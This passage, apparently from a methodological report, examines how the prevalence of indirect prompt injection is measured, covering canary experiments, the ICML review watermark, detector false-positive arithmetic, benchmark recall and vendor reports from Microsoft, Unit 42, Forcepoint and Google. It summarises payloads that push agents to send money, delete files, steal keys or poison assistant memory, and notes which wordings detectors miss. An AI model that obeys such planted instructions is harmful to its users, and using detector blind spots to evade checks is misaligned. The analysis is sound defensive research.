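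The evidence that the crawlers obeyed is weaker than it looks. GPTBot either left the name blank or sent the placeholder from the instruction unchanged. A program that copied the address from the page could do the same without a language model. Monperrus himself attributes five requests from Bytespider, another crawler, to mechanical copying, because they lacked the code and some included stray punctuation from the page. One Baiduspider request did give a name, "claude", but without the code. The code and a name each arrived at some point, but never in the same request.

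Getting no full confirmations in 11 days does not rule out that some AI systems obey the hidden text. By the rule of three, the result is compatible with an average of up to three confirmations per 11 days, or about 100 a year. Monperrus does not report how many AI systems read the pages, so we can't calculate what share obeyed. The experiment ended when an unknown person reported the hidden text to the hosting provider as a policy violation.

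### The ICML watermark

The organisers of ICML 2026 ran a much larger canary test by hiding instructions in submitted papers. Some reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs at all, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Each instruction asked for two particular phrases in the review, so if a reviewer gave the file to an LLM and pasted its output into the review form, the phrases appeared in the text. The organisers could therefore count these cases without the LLM having to contact a server.

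The organisers drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. This protects innocent reviewers, because the draw has nothing to do with how they write. If a review happens to contain five phrases from the list, the chance that both phrases chosen for that paper are among them is about (5 ÷ 170,000)², or roughly one in a billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, across all reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs, at 0.0001. People also checked every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer had not just mentioned the hidden instruction.

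The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those 506. The flagged reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews, but this understates the violation rate, because many reviewers were allowed to use LLMs for some purposes and so could not break the rule. If half of all reviews had been under the strict policy, the rate among those would have been about 2 per cent.

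Even that would be a lower bound. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. If models ignoring the instruction were the only source of missed cases, 795 detections would imply no more than about 1,000 violations. But a reviewer could also avoid detection by rewriting the output, removing the hidden text or typing in only part of the paper. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless users.

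This canary had a closed list of documents, a known set of authorised readers and a way to see each reader's output. A canary on a public web page has none of these, so it can show that some system obeyed but not how many others read the page.

### Running a canary

Researchers should decide whose behaviour they want to measure before placing a canary, because its location determines which systems can find it. A page on a personal website mostly reaches crawlers, a file on a decoy server reaches intruders, and a submitted paper reaches reviewers. The requested action must be harmless and leave a record that the researchers can see. If the readers cannot make web requests, the record has to appear in their output, as it did at ICML.

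Each copy needs a unique token, such as a random code or pair of phrases. A different token for each visit would be better, because it would link a response that follows the planted instruction to the visit that caused it. Researchers should also log ordinary page requests, which provide at least a rough denominator.

To learn how often a canary works, researchers should test it with several AI systems before publishing it. They need to label these tests and remove them from the results. Monperrus's 11 tests made up almost a fifth of all his logged requests. Researchers also need to check that the server records visitors' real addresses. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that a common server configuration silently replaces every visitor's address with the same internal one. The log then looks complete but cannot be used to count visitors.

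Researchers should confirm a hit in two stages, first detecting a response that contains the token and then ruling out the most likely innocent explanation. A crawler may have only copied the page, so the second stage should require something that is not on it, such as the answer to a simple question. A suspected AI hacker may be a curious person, which is why Palisade measured response speed. A review may contain the token by coincidence or because it discusses the canary, so someone has to read it. Researchers should report the results of both stages, as Palisade does, because the first may include false positives and the second may discard real cases.

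Researchers should tell the hosting provider about the experiment, so that a complaint is less likely to end it early. They should also fix its length in advance, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop when the count looks interesting.

### Readers that a canary misses

A canary records a reader only if several things happen in succession:

recorded events = readings × share that notice the instruction × share that obey × share able to leave a record

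Suppose that agents read a canary 1,000 times. If 80 per cent of them receive the hidden text, 10 per cent of those obey it, and half of those that obey can make a web request, the log will record 40 events. If a new model halves the share that obey, the log will record 20, although just as many agents read the page. A falling count may therefore reflect better resistance to injection rather than a drop in the number of agents in use.

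This problem is growing because, as Pasquini and colleagues (who include an author of the Palisade study) point out, developers increasingly train models and build the software around them to resist planted instructions. They propose decoys that do not rely on obedience. For example, a fake server might require a short written explanation before it releases credentials. An agent writes the explanation to get the credentials, and the wording gives clues about the model behind it.

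In tests, this approach, combined with asking for the model's name during the connection, identified the correct model out of 15 candidates in at least 90 per cent of cases. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still provided useful evidence. The researchers ran these agents themselves, so the results do not show how many agents attack real servers. The method could also mistake an unfamiliar model for the most similar candidate. Still, it would catch some agents that read a planted instruction and ignore it.

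### Canaries in archive scans

Canaries can also distort the other ways of counting. A scan that finds a canary on a public page will correctly count it as a validated instance, even if a researcher planted it to study attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 traps for AI bots on just 41 pages and 18 hosts, about 15 per page.

| | All planted instructions | Honeypot type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
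| Instances | 15,387 | 598 | 3.9% |
| Pages | 11,722 | 41 | 0.3% |
| Hosts | 2,042 | 18 | 0.9% |

The effect on the total is therefore small, especially when researchers count pages or hosts, but it could be much larger for the most serious categories. An instruction that tells an agent to send information to an outside address looks like attempted theft, and all but two of the 598 use language meant to lift a model's restrictions. Khodayari and colleagues put the 598 in a separate defensive category. Classifying them as theft would raise the theft count from 13 instances to 611.

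People also mistake canaries for attacks. The Transmitter reports that the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used chatbots. One reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind when he found hidden instructions in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them online.

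Conference canaries are numerous compared with what scans of the web have found. ICML's 497 rejections were about 2 per cent of its submissions, so the organisers must have marked roughly 25,000 files, more than twice the number of pages Khodayari and colleagues collected. Reviewers' copies are confidential, but some marked files could become public. Another NeurIPS reviewer, Sara Atito, found the instruction in the organisers' version of her own paper, and an author who posted that version online would also publish the canary.

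Researchers who run canaries could reduce the number that scans count as real injections by publishing the canaries' wording and dates once the experiment ends, so that scanning teams can remove the matches. They could also ask Common Crawl's crawler to stay away, since it follows such requests. But if they extended the request to all crawlers, the canary would miss those that comply and record mostly those that don't.

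## Detector counts from deployed assistants and security products

Companies that run AI assistants or sell security software can look for planted instructions in private mailboxes and documents, which outside researchers cannot search. Their detectors scan content as customers use the products and send telemetry back to the company. The counts depend on both the detector's settings and what attackers do.

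### How a document becomes an event

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her unread emails. The product passes the text of each email to a classifier, which scores how closely the text resembles an injection, from 0 to 1. The product records an event whenever a score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen, such as 0.5. It may also block the email or ask the user what to do. An analyst later removes duplicate events and counts the rest.

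A detector's position determines what it counts. In Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude operate websites, Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context. A correct alarm there means that Claude encountered an injection. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, another classifier checks each action before Claude carries it out. An alarm there may mean that Claude had started to obey an injected instruction. A security product that inspects incoming mail also counts emails that no assistant ever opens.

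Adding alarms from different detectors could count the same email twice. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) notes, for example, that Microsoft inspects incoming mail with its Defender product and has separate safeguards for content that its Copilot assistant reads.

Removing duplicates can change the total by several orders of magnitude. If a newsletter with one planted instruction reaches 5,000 mailboxes and the product scans each copy three times, the attack could be counted as 15,000 events, 5,000 emails or one template. Assistants can also create copies. In a test described by The Hacker News, Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document, and Copilot copied them into the report it was drafting. When he used that report in another session, Copilot copied them again. A detector that caught every copy would record several injections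 in a company's own files, even if an outsider had planted only one.

### What the vendor can and cannot see

A detector inside an assistant scans the text that the assistant receives. It covers pages behind logins, and it can catch a cloaked page because the site has already served the agent the version meant for agents. Dividing real detections by pages read also gives an encounter rate, in which popular pages count for more because agents read them more often.

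The log omits text that scored below the threshold, which vendors rarely have a reason to keep. It also omits customers who have opted out of sharing data and everyone who uses another company's product. Coverage can be incomplete even within one product. Microsoft says its injection classifiers may not be available in every Copilot scenario, according to The Hacker News, so a low count for some feature could mean no classifier was running there.

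Telemetry also records people who are not attacking anyone. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) notes that the company's monitors can catch researchers testing injections on its platform. These tests may look exactly like attacks in the log, and they are probably most common just after a product launch.

### Base rates

Suppose a vendor scans 100 million documents, and 10 in every million contain an injection. That makes 1,000 documents with an injection and 99,999,000 harmless ones. The detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

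True alarms: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

False alarms: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The detector is good by ordinary standards, but fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are for real injections, because harmless documents outnumber injections by 100,000 to one. A vendor that published the raw total would report about 1,009 injections per million documents, about a hundred times the true rate.

A stricter threshold can instead make the reported rate too low. Suppose the vendor raises the threshold until the detector wrongly flags only one harmless document in 10 million, and recall falls to 20 per cent. The detector then produces 200 true alarms and 10 false ones. Reviewers who checked the alarms would find that 95 per cent were real, yet the reported rate would be about a fifth of the true rate.

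| Threshold | Recall | False positives per million harmless documents | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Apparent injections per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 1,009 |
| Medium | 60% | 4 | 600 | 400 | 60% | 10 |
| Strict | 20% | 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 95% | 2.1 |

The medium threshold gives exactly the right rate only because its 400 false alarms happen to offset its 400 missed injections, so a plausible total is not evidence that the detector is accurate.

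For true alarms to outnumber false ones, the false-positive rate must be lower than the prevalence multiplied by recall. If 10 documents per million contain an injection and the detector catches 90 per cent of them, it must raise fewer than 9 false alarms per million harmless documents. By the rule of three, a vendor would need to test about 333,000 harmless documents without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident of this. Benchmarks for injection detectors usually contain a few thousand.

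Correcting the prevalence for false positives doesn't help much here, because a 1% relative error in the loose detector's false positive rate would shift the estimate by about 11 per million, which is more than the true prevalence.

Reviewing a random sample of alarms works better. Among 1,000 alarms from the loose detector, reviewers would expect to find about nine real injections. The Poisson interval for nine events is roughly 4 to 17, so the vendor could estimate that its 100,899 alarms included between 400 and 1,700 real injections. This range is wide but much closer to the truth than the raw total. The vendor would still need the detector's recall to estimate how many injections it missed, and the reviewers would need permission to read customers' documents.

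### Recall on the content that web agents read

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on content like what browsing agents see. The researchers collected 991 malicious texts from published attacks, including forum comments, emails, image captions and parts of web pages, and added 2,707 harmless texts of the same kinds. Two people marked which malicious texts contained an explicit instruction. The detectors had not been trained on attacks against web agents.

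The best single detector overall was PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. The researchers also combined all five text detectors and counted a text as caught if any of them flagged it.

| Malicious text | Number | Caught by the best single detector for that type | Caught by at least one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page elements asking for personal data, with an explicit instruction | 62 | 100% | 100% |
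| Other page text with an explicit instruction | 114 | 96% | 98% |
| Forum comments and issue reports | 84 | 61% | 61% |
| Emails and messages | 31 | 55% | 71% |
| Image captions with an explicit instruction | 94 | 40% | 40% |
| Image captions without one | 204 | 8% | 8% |
| Page elements asking for personal data, without an explicit instruction | 186 | 0% | 0% |
| Pop-up windows | 216 | 1% | 1% |

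Recall depends heavily on explicit wording. For page elements that try to collect personal data, it drops from 100 per cent to zero without an explicit instruction. The pop-ups are an exception. Each contains an instruction, but the researchers think the surrounding text obscures it.

The researchers also rewrote the forum comments to remove explicit commands while keeping their purpose, and PromptArmor's recall fell from 70 to 36 per cent. The paper's main results give 61 per cent for the original comments, with no explanation of the difference, but the drop is substantial from either figure. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might recognise more of the rewritten comments.

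Detectors therefore have the same bias as archive scans that search for well-known phrases. If a vendor's telemetry and a web scan both find mostly crude commands, their agreement is weak evidence that attackers use little else.

Detector counts also depend on the format that a product scans. GPT-4o caught 75 per cent of the pop-up attacks when the researchers showed it screenshots of the pages, but only about 1 per cent when they gave it the text. Two vendors whose customers met the same pop-ups could therefore report very different numbers if one scanned images and the other scanned text.

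PromptArmor wrongly flagged 3 of the 2,707 harmless texts, or 0.11 per cent, which is close to the rate in the 100-million-document example. With only three false positives, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3 per cent. The combined detector wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the same texts.

These rates apply to single pieces of text, and a page contains several. Liu and colleagues calculate the effect for forum pages, which had an average of 6.717 comments or issue reports each. The combined detector wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of these texts. If errors are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one false alarm is:

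1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 0.155

About 15 per cent of harmless pages would therefore trigger an alarm, and an agent that reads ten such pages would get a false alarm in about 81 per cent of tasks. Errors probably cluster on certain pages, which would lower both figures, but a vendor that reports the share of sessions with an alarm will still get a higher number than one that reports the share of texts.

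### Data unlike the training set

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026, a different Liu) tests whether a detector's benchmark score predicts its performance inside an agent. It covers 15 detectors and three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates tasks such as banking and office work, τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers about code.

Liu first ran the tool calls that solve each AgentDojo and τ-bench task, with no attack present and no language model involved, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then placed attacks in the simulated data, repeated the calls, and labelled any result that changed as injected. This avoids the doubtful labels that come from searching for known phrases.

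For each benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that each detector flagged 1 per cent of harmless items, and then measured recall. The table shows five of the detectors and the share of harmless tool results that each flagged at its default threshold.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
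| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A vendor using PIGuard would catch 2 per cent of the AgentDojo injections, and one using Prismor would catch 72 per cent. Even if their customers received identical traffic and both vendors discarded every false alarm, their counts would differ by a factor of 34. On BIPIA, the vendor using PIGuard would catch more than the one using Prismor.

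PIGuard's high score on BIPIA probably comes from its training data, which includes 1,116 BIPIA examples. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52 per cent of the injections that used those instructions and 56 per cent of those that used the other nine, so training on the wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

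Detection rates also depend on the type of request. Some BIPIA injections are requests for a harmless task unrelated to what the user wanted. PIGuard caught 93 per cent of these, the next best detector 39 per cent, and the others at most 20 per cent.

Liu considers the recall figures upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed and not adapted to any particular detector. The 1 per cent false-positive rate is far too high for counting injections. In the example of 100 million documents, it would produce a million false alarms for at most 1,000 real injections. The table shows zero for Horizon-Labs because it flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but by the rule of three its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.9 per cent.

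*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used 18 datasets to compare two ways of testing classifiers. The usual method takes training and test examples from the same datasets, while the stricter one keeps the test dataset out of training entirely. The usual method gave scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious text above a random harmless one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which several production detectors failed on indirect attacks.

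False positives can rise just as sharply on new data. One detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.98 on held-out data similar to its training set, but it blocked about a third of harmless, security-related text from an outside source. Articles that discuss attacks also cause most false matches in web scans, so using a classifier does not necessarily remove that problem.

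*AlignSentinel* (2026) offers some evidence of better transfer. Its detector distinguishes instructions that fit the user's task from those that conflict with it, and the paper reports strong results on two benchmarks not used in training. The developers ran the tests themselves, and for one of the benchmarks they used 100 sampled examples combined with five kinds of attack. The results show that some detectors can generalise, but not that a detector will do so on a company's real email.

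Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, argues that AgentDojo relies too heavily on simple commands and that real pages are messier, The Decoder reports. It sees the greatest threat in attacks disguised as normal site content, according to the same report. The company built its own benchmark of 14,719 examples to resemble real browsing, according to CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats*. Its BrowseSafe detector caught about 91 per cent of the attacks in that benchmark, but this rate can't be used to correct a count from real browsing unless the mix of real attacks is similar.

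### Microsoft's study of AI links in email

In February 2026, Microsoft published one of the few studies based on detections by a security product in real traffic. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", because the assistant could favour the company behind the site in later conversations.

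Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The post does not report how many links or emails they examined, how many emails contained each prompt, how many people clicked, or how many assistants stored the instruction. Without these figures, readers cannot calculate a prevalence or an encounter rate.

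Microsoft calls the practice a "growing trend" and thinks it is already widespread. The 31 companies are unlikely to have acted as one campaign, which gives some support to the claim that the practice is widespread. But the figures cover a single period, so they can't show growth. Microsoft also traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons, so many of the prompts may come from a few templates.

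Two of the study's findings may partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. Microsoft notes that every case involved a real business and not a hacker or scammer, but it counted only prompts with a promotional purpose, which scammers are less likely to write. It also notes that every prompt included wording such as "remember" or "as a trusted source". The search queries it published for customers look for such words, including "memory", "authoritative" and "cite". Microsoft does not state whether its researchers began with the same list. If they did, they would have found only prompts with such wording.

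The queries would match a ChatGPT link that a colleague shared with a prompt asking it to "cite your sources," so their results would need review before anyone used them for a count. Customers could then divide the confirmed cases by the total number of links to AI assistants in the same logs to get a prevalence. Another published query identifies users who clicked, and counting clicks would come closer to measuring encounters.

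Whether these links are indirect prompt injection is also debatable. As in the usual case, a third party writes the instruction and the user does not notice it. But the text arrives in the box where users type their own requests, not in outside content that the assistant reads. Microsoft lists such links separately from instructions embedded in documents, emails or web pages. Adding the 50 prompts to a count of instructions planted in pages would combine two routes that need different detectors.

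### What assistant makers say about attempts in use

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". Because OpenAI runs one of the most widely used assistants, this is meaningful evidence that the attacks its monitors could recognise were not common then. But OpenAI did not define "significant" or give a number of attempts, and its monitors may miss subtle injections. The statement is also almost a year old, and the current version of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* does not repeat it.

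OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes looking "across our global footprint for potential attacks" to copy attackers' techniques and train against them. The company evidently collects the data for a count, but the post doesn't give one. Its detailed example, in which an email makes the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss, comes from an automated attacker that OpenAI built.

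Anthropic publishes success rates for attacks in its own tests. These rates estimate how often Claude obeys a strong attack, not how often users encounter one. In a test of the browser extension, an attacker program got 100 attempts in each simulated environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 7.6 per cent with the older safeguards. Anthropic reports less than 0.08 per cent for a later configuration with Claude Opus 4.8, but the tests may have changed between the two reports, so the figures may not be comparable.

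Google's documents are similar. Gavish describes measuring the "real-world impact" of better defences by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications, with and without each defence. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* uses a fictitious email agent and several programs that search for successful attacks. It mentions monitoring tools but gives no results from them.

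Microsoft's 50 prompts are therefore the only count from live traffic in these companies' documents, and even that has no denominator.

### When the count moves but the attackers don't

The number of events depends on four quantities:

events = documents scanned × (encounter rate × recall + (1 − encounter rate) × false-positive rate)

The encounter rate here is the share of scanned documents that contain an injection, and it is the only one of the four quantities that attackers mainly control. The table starts with the loose detector from the earlier example and changes one thing at a time.

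| Change | Documents | Recall | False-positive rate | Events | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 90% | 0.10% | 100,899 | |
| Stricter threshold | 100 million | 85% | 0.05% | 50,850 | −50% |
| Retrained model | 100 million | 95% | 0.15% | 150,949 | +50% |
| Twice as many users | 200 million | 90% | 0.10% | 201,798 | +100% |
| Twice as many injections per document | 100 million | 90% | 0.10% | 101,798 | +1% |

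A real doubling of attacks raises the count by less than 1 per cent, because almost all the events are false alarms. Each of the other changes moves the count by at least half, even though none of them involves attackers. With the strict detector, the same doubling would raise the count from 210 to 410. A strict threshold therefore shows the trend much better, as long as recall stays the same, although it estimates the number of injections poorly.

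Recall often changes because companies update detectors in response to new attacks. OpenAI says it can update its monitors rapidly, and Gavish describes quick configuration changes for immediate threats, followed by retraining on synthetic variants of each new attack. If an attack has been circulating since March and the detector learns to recognise it in June, the log will show a sudden outbreak that starts on the date of the update.

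Growth in users is easier to correct for, but only if the vendor publishes how much content it scanned. Anthropic began testing its browser extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, later opened it to all Max subscribers, and now offers it on every paid plan. Suppose each user's agent reads 1,000 pages a month and 10 pages per million contain an injection. A thousand users would encounter 10 injections a month, and 100,000 users would encounter 1,000. The company's security team would have a hundred times as many incidents to deal with, but the risk per page would be the same. The risk per page could also change if later users visit different sites from the early testers.

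Small engineering changes can have equally large effects. The Sheltron detector accepts a label for the type of text being checked. When Liu changed the label from a generic one to "tool result", the share of harmless τ-bench results that it flagged fell from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent. A developer who made the same correction would see false alarms on similar text drop by about 95 per cent.

Changes in harmless content can also change detector counts. Suppose 100,000 of the 100 million documents are harmless discussions of computer security, and a detector flags a third of them, as one did in *PIDS-Bench*. That would produce about 33,000 false alarms. If a widely reported attack doubled the number of such documents the next month, the detector would raise about 33,000 more false alarms, and the increase in articles about prompt injection would look like an increase in attacks.

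Vendors can separate these causes by running the old and new versions of a detector on the same traffic for a few weeks after each update. The difference between the two counts is the change due to the detector. If vendors are allowed to keep content, they can also store a random sample from each month and score all the samples with the newest version. This makes the months comparable, although the counts will still miss attacks that the newest version cannot recognise.

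## What vendors publish and what they leave out

To correct a count for missed instructions and false alarms, a reader needs to know what the researchers searched, how they searched it and what they found. The table compares five public reports on these points. Companies that sell AI or security products published four of them. The fifth, a study by Khodayari and colleagues, serves as a standard for comparison.

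| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 | Sewani, for Forcepoint | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population searched | About half of one Common Crawl snapshot | Several Common Crawl snapshots | The company's telemetry, not described further | The public web, not described further | AI-related links in email |
| Period | October 2025 | November 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 60 days |
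| Detection rule | 3,963 phrases, then people | Popular phrases, then Gemini, then people | Not stated | Four phrases, then an unexplained check | Only partly stated |
| Absolute count | 12,075 instances, 9,676 pages, 285 hosts | None | None, but 12 examples | 10 examples | 50 prompts, 31 companies |
| Denominator | 1.2 billion pages, 24.8 million hosts | 2 to 3 billion pages per snapshot | None | None | None |
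| Share judged hostile | 58 to 68 per cent, including finds from Censys and Shodan | Not stated | 38 to 63 per cent of high or critical severity | All ten | All promotional |
| Error rate | Reviewers rejected 57 per cent of matches | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only Khodayari and colleagues give a count and a denominator from the same search, so readers can calculate prevalence only from their report. None of the five teams estimates how many instructions its search missed.

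### Unit 42's shares

In March 2026, Unit 42 broke down its detections by attacker intent and other features, but gave only percentages. The table shows the shares by intent, with Unit 42's severity grades.

| Intent | Severity | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant output | Low | 28.6% |
| Data destruction | Critical | 14.2% |
| Getting past AI content moderation | High | 9.5% or 5.5% |
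| Promoting a malicious site in AI recommendations | High | 8.1% |
| Making an AI system refuse to read the page | Medium | 8.1% |
| Unauthorised transactions | High | 6.2% |
| Others | Not stated | 24.8% |

Unit 42 gives the share for content moderation as 9.5 per cent in the text and 5.5 per cent in the description attached to the pie chart. The text is probably right, because it ranks this intent third, and 5.5 per cent would put it sixth among the named intents. Yet even with 9.5 per cent, the seven shares add up to only 99.5, and rounding can account for at most 0.35 points of the shortfall. For instructions hidden in HTML attributes, the text gives 19.8 per cent and the chart description 18.6. Only the higher figure makes the shares by delivery method add up to 100. Readers could have resolved these small discrepancies if Unit 42 had published the counts.

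Unit 42 must have had at least 106 detections, because no smaller total can produce a share that rounds to 14.2 per cent. It could also have had 100,000. With 106 detections, the share for data destruction would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 22 per cent, even if the detections were a random sample.

Unit 42 also does not say whether its shares by intent count pages or prompts. The difference could be large, because one page it describes, a scam advertisement, contains 24 injection attempts. If the shares count prompts and the total was about 250, that page alone would account for the entire 9.5 per cent share for content moderation.

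Unit 42's shares are very different from those Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan data. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in 157 of 15,387 instances, or 1 per cent, and in 1.2 per cent of both pages and hosts, against Unit 42's 14.2 per cent for data destruction. Unit 42 also classes 37.8 per cent of its detections as visible plain text, while Khodayari and colleagues found that 236 of the 2,939 instructions they could test in ordinary page elements, or 8 per cent, were visible. Unit 42 may have searched a different set of sites, or its detectors may be better at finding dangerous requests than harmless ones. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company has published neither the set of sites it searched nor its detection rule.

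Other figures need a baseline that Unit 42 doesn't supply. For example, 73.2 per cent of the affected pages are on .com domains, but readers can't tell whether .com sites are riskier without knowing what share of the scanned pages were on .com domains.

### Forcepoint's ten payloads

In April 2026, Sewani described ten payloads (the planted texts) that Forcepoint found by "active threat hunting". Threat hunters look for cases, so the ten are not a representative sample. Two try to send money through PayPal or Stripe. Others try to delete files, obtain an API key (a credential that gives a program access to a service) or open a site's administration page. The remaining five try to make an AI system refuse a request, promote a site or its owner, or add unwanted content to its output.

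Sewani calls the payloads verified, but he does not say how he verified them or how many pages matched the four trigger phrases. If 20 pages matched and ten were real, the search had a precision of 50 per cent. If 20,000 matched, either almost all were harmless, which would suggest that injections are rare, or Sewani chose ten from a much larger set of real injections, which would suggest that they are common.

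Even the search rule is uncertain. Sewani quotes one payload containing "If you are an AI assistant", which matches none of the four phrases. The page may contain one of them elsewhere, or Forcepoint may have searched for more phrases than it listed.

That payload also tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, players win by finding a secret string called a flag, so the page may belong to a puzzle whose author wanted to stop players from using AI. Sewani classes the payload as an attempt to steal an API key. Another payload sits beneath a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the author chose the label to look like an innocent developer's note, but it could equally be a joke. There are only ten cases, so reclassifying these two as benign would lower the hostile share from 100 to 80 per cent.

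Sewani also concludes that wordings shared between sites "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". His post describes only one site that uses such a wording, and bloggers copying a trick from one another would also produce shared wordings. Help Net Security, which covered the Google and Forcepoint research together, wrote that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

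Reports from different vendors can overlap. One site with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Forcepoint's ten examples and Unit 42's twelve, so the two lists contain 21 distinct cases. Readers can spot this duplicate because both companies published the addresses, but they have no way to check for duplicates among the detections behind Unit 42's percentages.

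Another of Sewani's cases is hidden text that sends the AI system's user to the site and ends with "Stop here". It closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host. If the host is the same, one site owner's decision counts as one payload in Forcepoint's report and as 1,262 instances in Khodayari and colleagues' data.

### Google's 32 per cent

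Google reports "a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category" between November 2025 and February 2026. The category covers attempts to steal or destroy data. Google left out the counts needed to judge whether the increase could be due to chance.

If finds are independent of one another, a count of n typically varies by about √n from one snapshot to the next. For two counts a and b, a simple test divides the change by the variation expected from chance:

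z = (b − a) ÷ √(a + b)

A value below about 2 is within the range expected from chance. The table applies the formula to three invented pairs of counts, each with a rise of 32 per cent.

| November | February | z | 95 per cent interval for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 1.05 | −21% to +122% |
| 88 | 116 | 1.96 | 0% to +74% |
| 2,500 | 3,300 | 10.5 | +25% to +39% |

A rise from 25 to 33 finds could therefore occur even if the true rate fell, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 is far too large to be chance. For a rise of this proportion, chance becomes an unlikely explanation once the November count is above about 90.

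Data from Khodayari and colleagues give a rough idea of which row is closest. They searched 1.2 billion archived pages plus Censys and Shodan, and found destructive commands or attempted theft on at most 151 pages and 34 hosts. A full snapshot is about twice as large, so a similar search might find up to 300 such pages on up to 70 hosts. A 32 per cent increase from 300 pages would pass the test (z = 3.6), but the same increase from 70 hosts would not (z = 1.8). Google does not state which unit it used.

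The page result is less convincing than it looks, because one operator's decision can affect hundreds of pages. In the same data, two templates, each found on a single host, cover 458 and 359 pages. Together they could raise a count from 2,500 to 3,300, even though at most two people had done anything new. With smaller counts, one site with eight affected pages could produce the whole rise from 25 to 33. Counting hosts or templates would largely remove this problem.

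The archive also changes from month to month. Google says a snapshot contains two to three billion pages, and a snapshot of 2.64 billion is 32 per cent larger than one of 2 billion. If Google compared raw counts, a change in size within that range could explain the entire rise. Dividing by the number of pages would correct for size but not for a change in the mix of sites. A snapshot with more personal blogs, for example, would probably contain more pranks and experiments.

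The phrase "relative increase" could also mean that Google measured the malicious share of its finds. Suppose it found 50 malicious texts among 1,000 in November and 50 among 758 in February. The malicious share would have risen by 32 per cent because Google found fewer harmless texts, without any increase in malicious texts.

Google could rule out changes in the mix of sites by comparing only hosts that appear in both snapshots. This would also make small numbers more informative. If eight hosts had gained a malicious instruction and none had lost one, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be less than 1 in 100, even though the total had only risen from 25 to 33. Google scanned several snapshots, so it could also publish the figure for each to show whether the rise was steady or came from a single jump. Help Net Security called the rise "a sharp uptick", but the published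 figure is not enough to support that description.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

Security companies sell protection, so they benefit when customers worry about a threat. Unit 42 recommends several Palo Alto Networks products in its post and lists phone numbers for its incident response team. Sewani ends by saying that Forcepoint blocks the addresses he found. Both describe indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized", although Unit 42's largest category is irrelevant output.

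This interest also affects what the companies treat as a threat. Both posts end with indicators of compromise, which are addresses and other traces that defenders use to recognise an attack. Unit 42's list includes Bailey's blog post with the hidden request for cabbages, alongside a site that impersonates a betting company. Forcepoint's list includes the site owner who asked AI summaries to credit him. Unit 42 rates Bailey's text as low severity, but a reader who counted attackers by the addresses on its list would include him.

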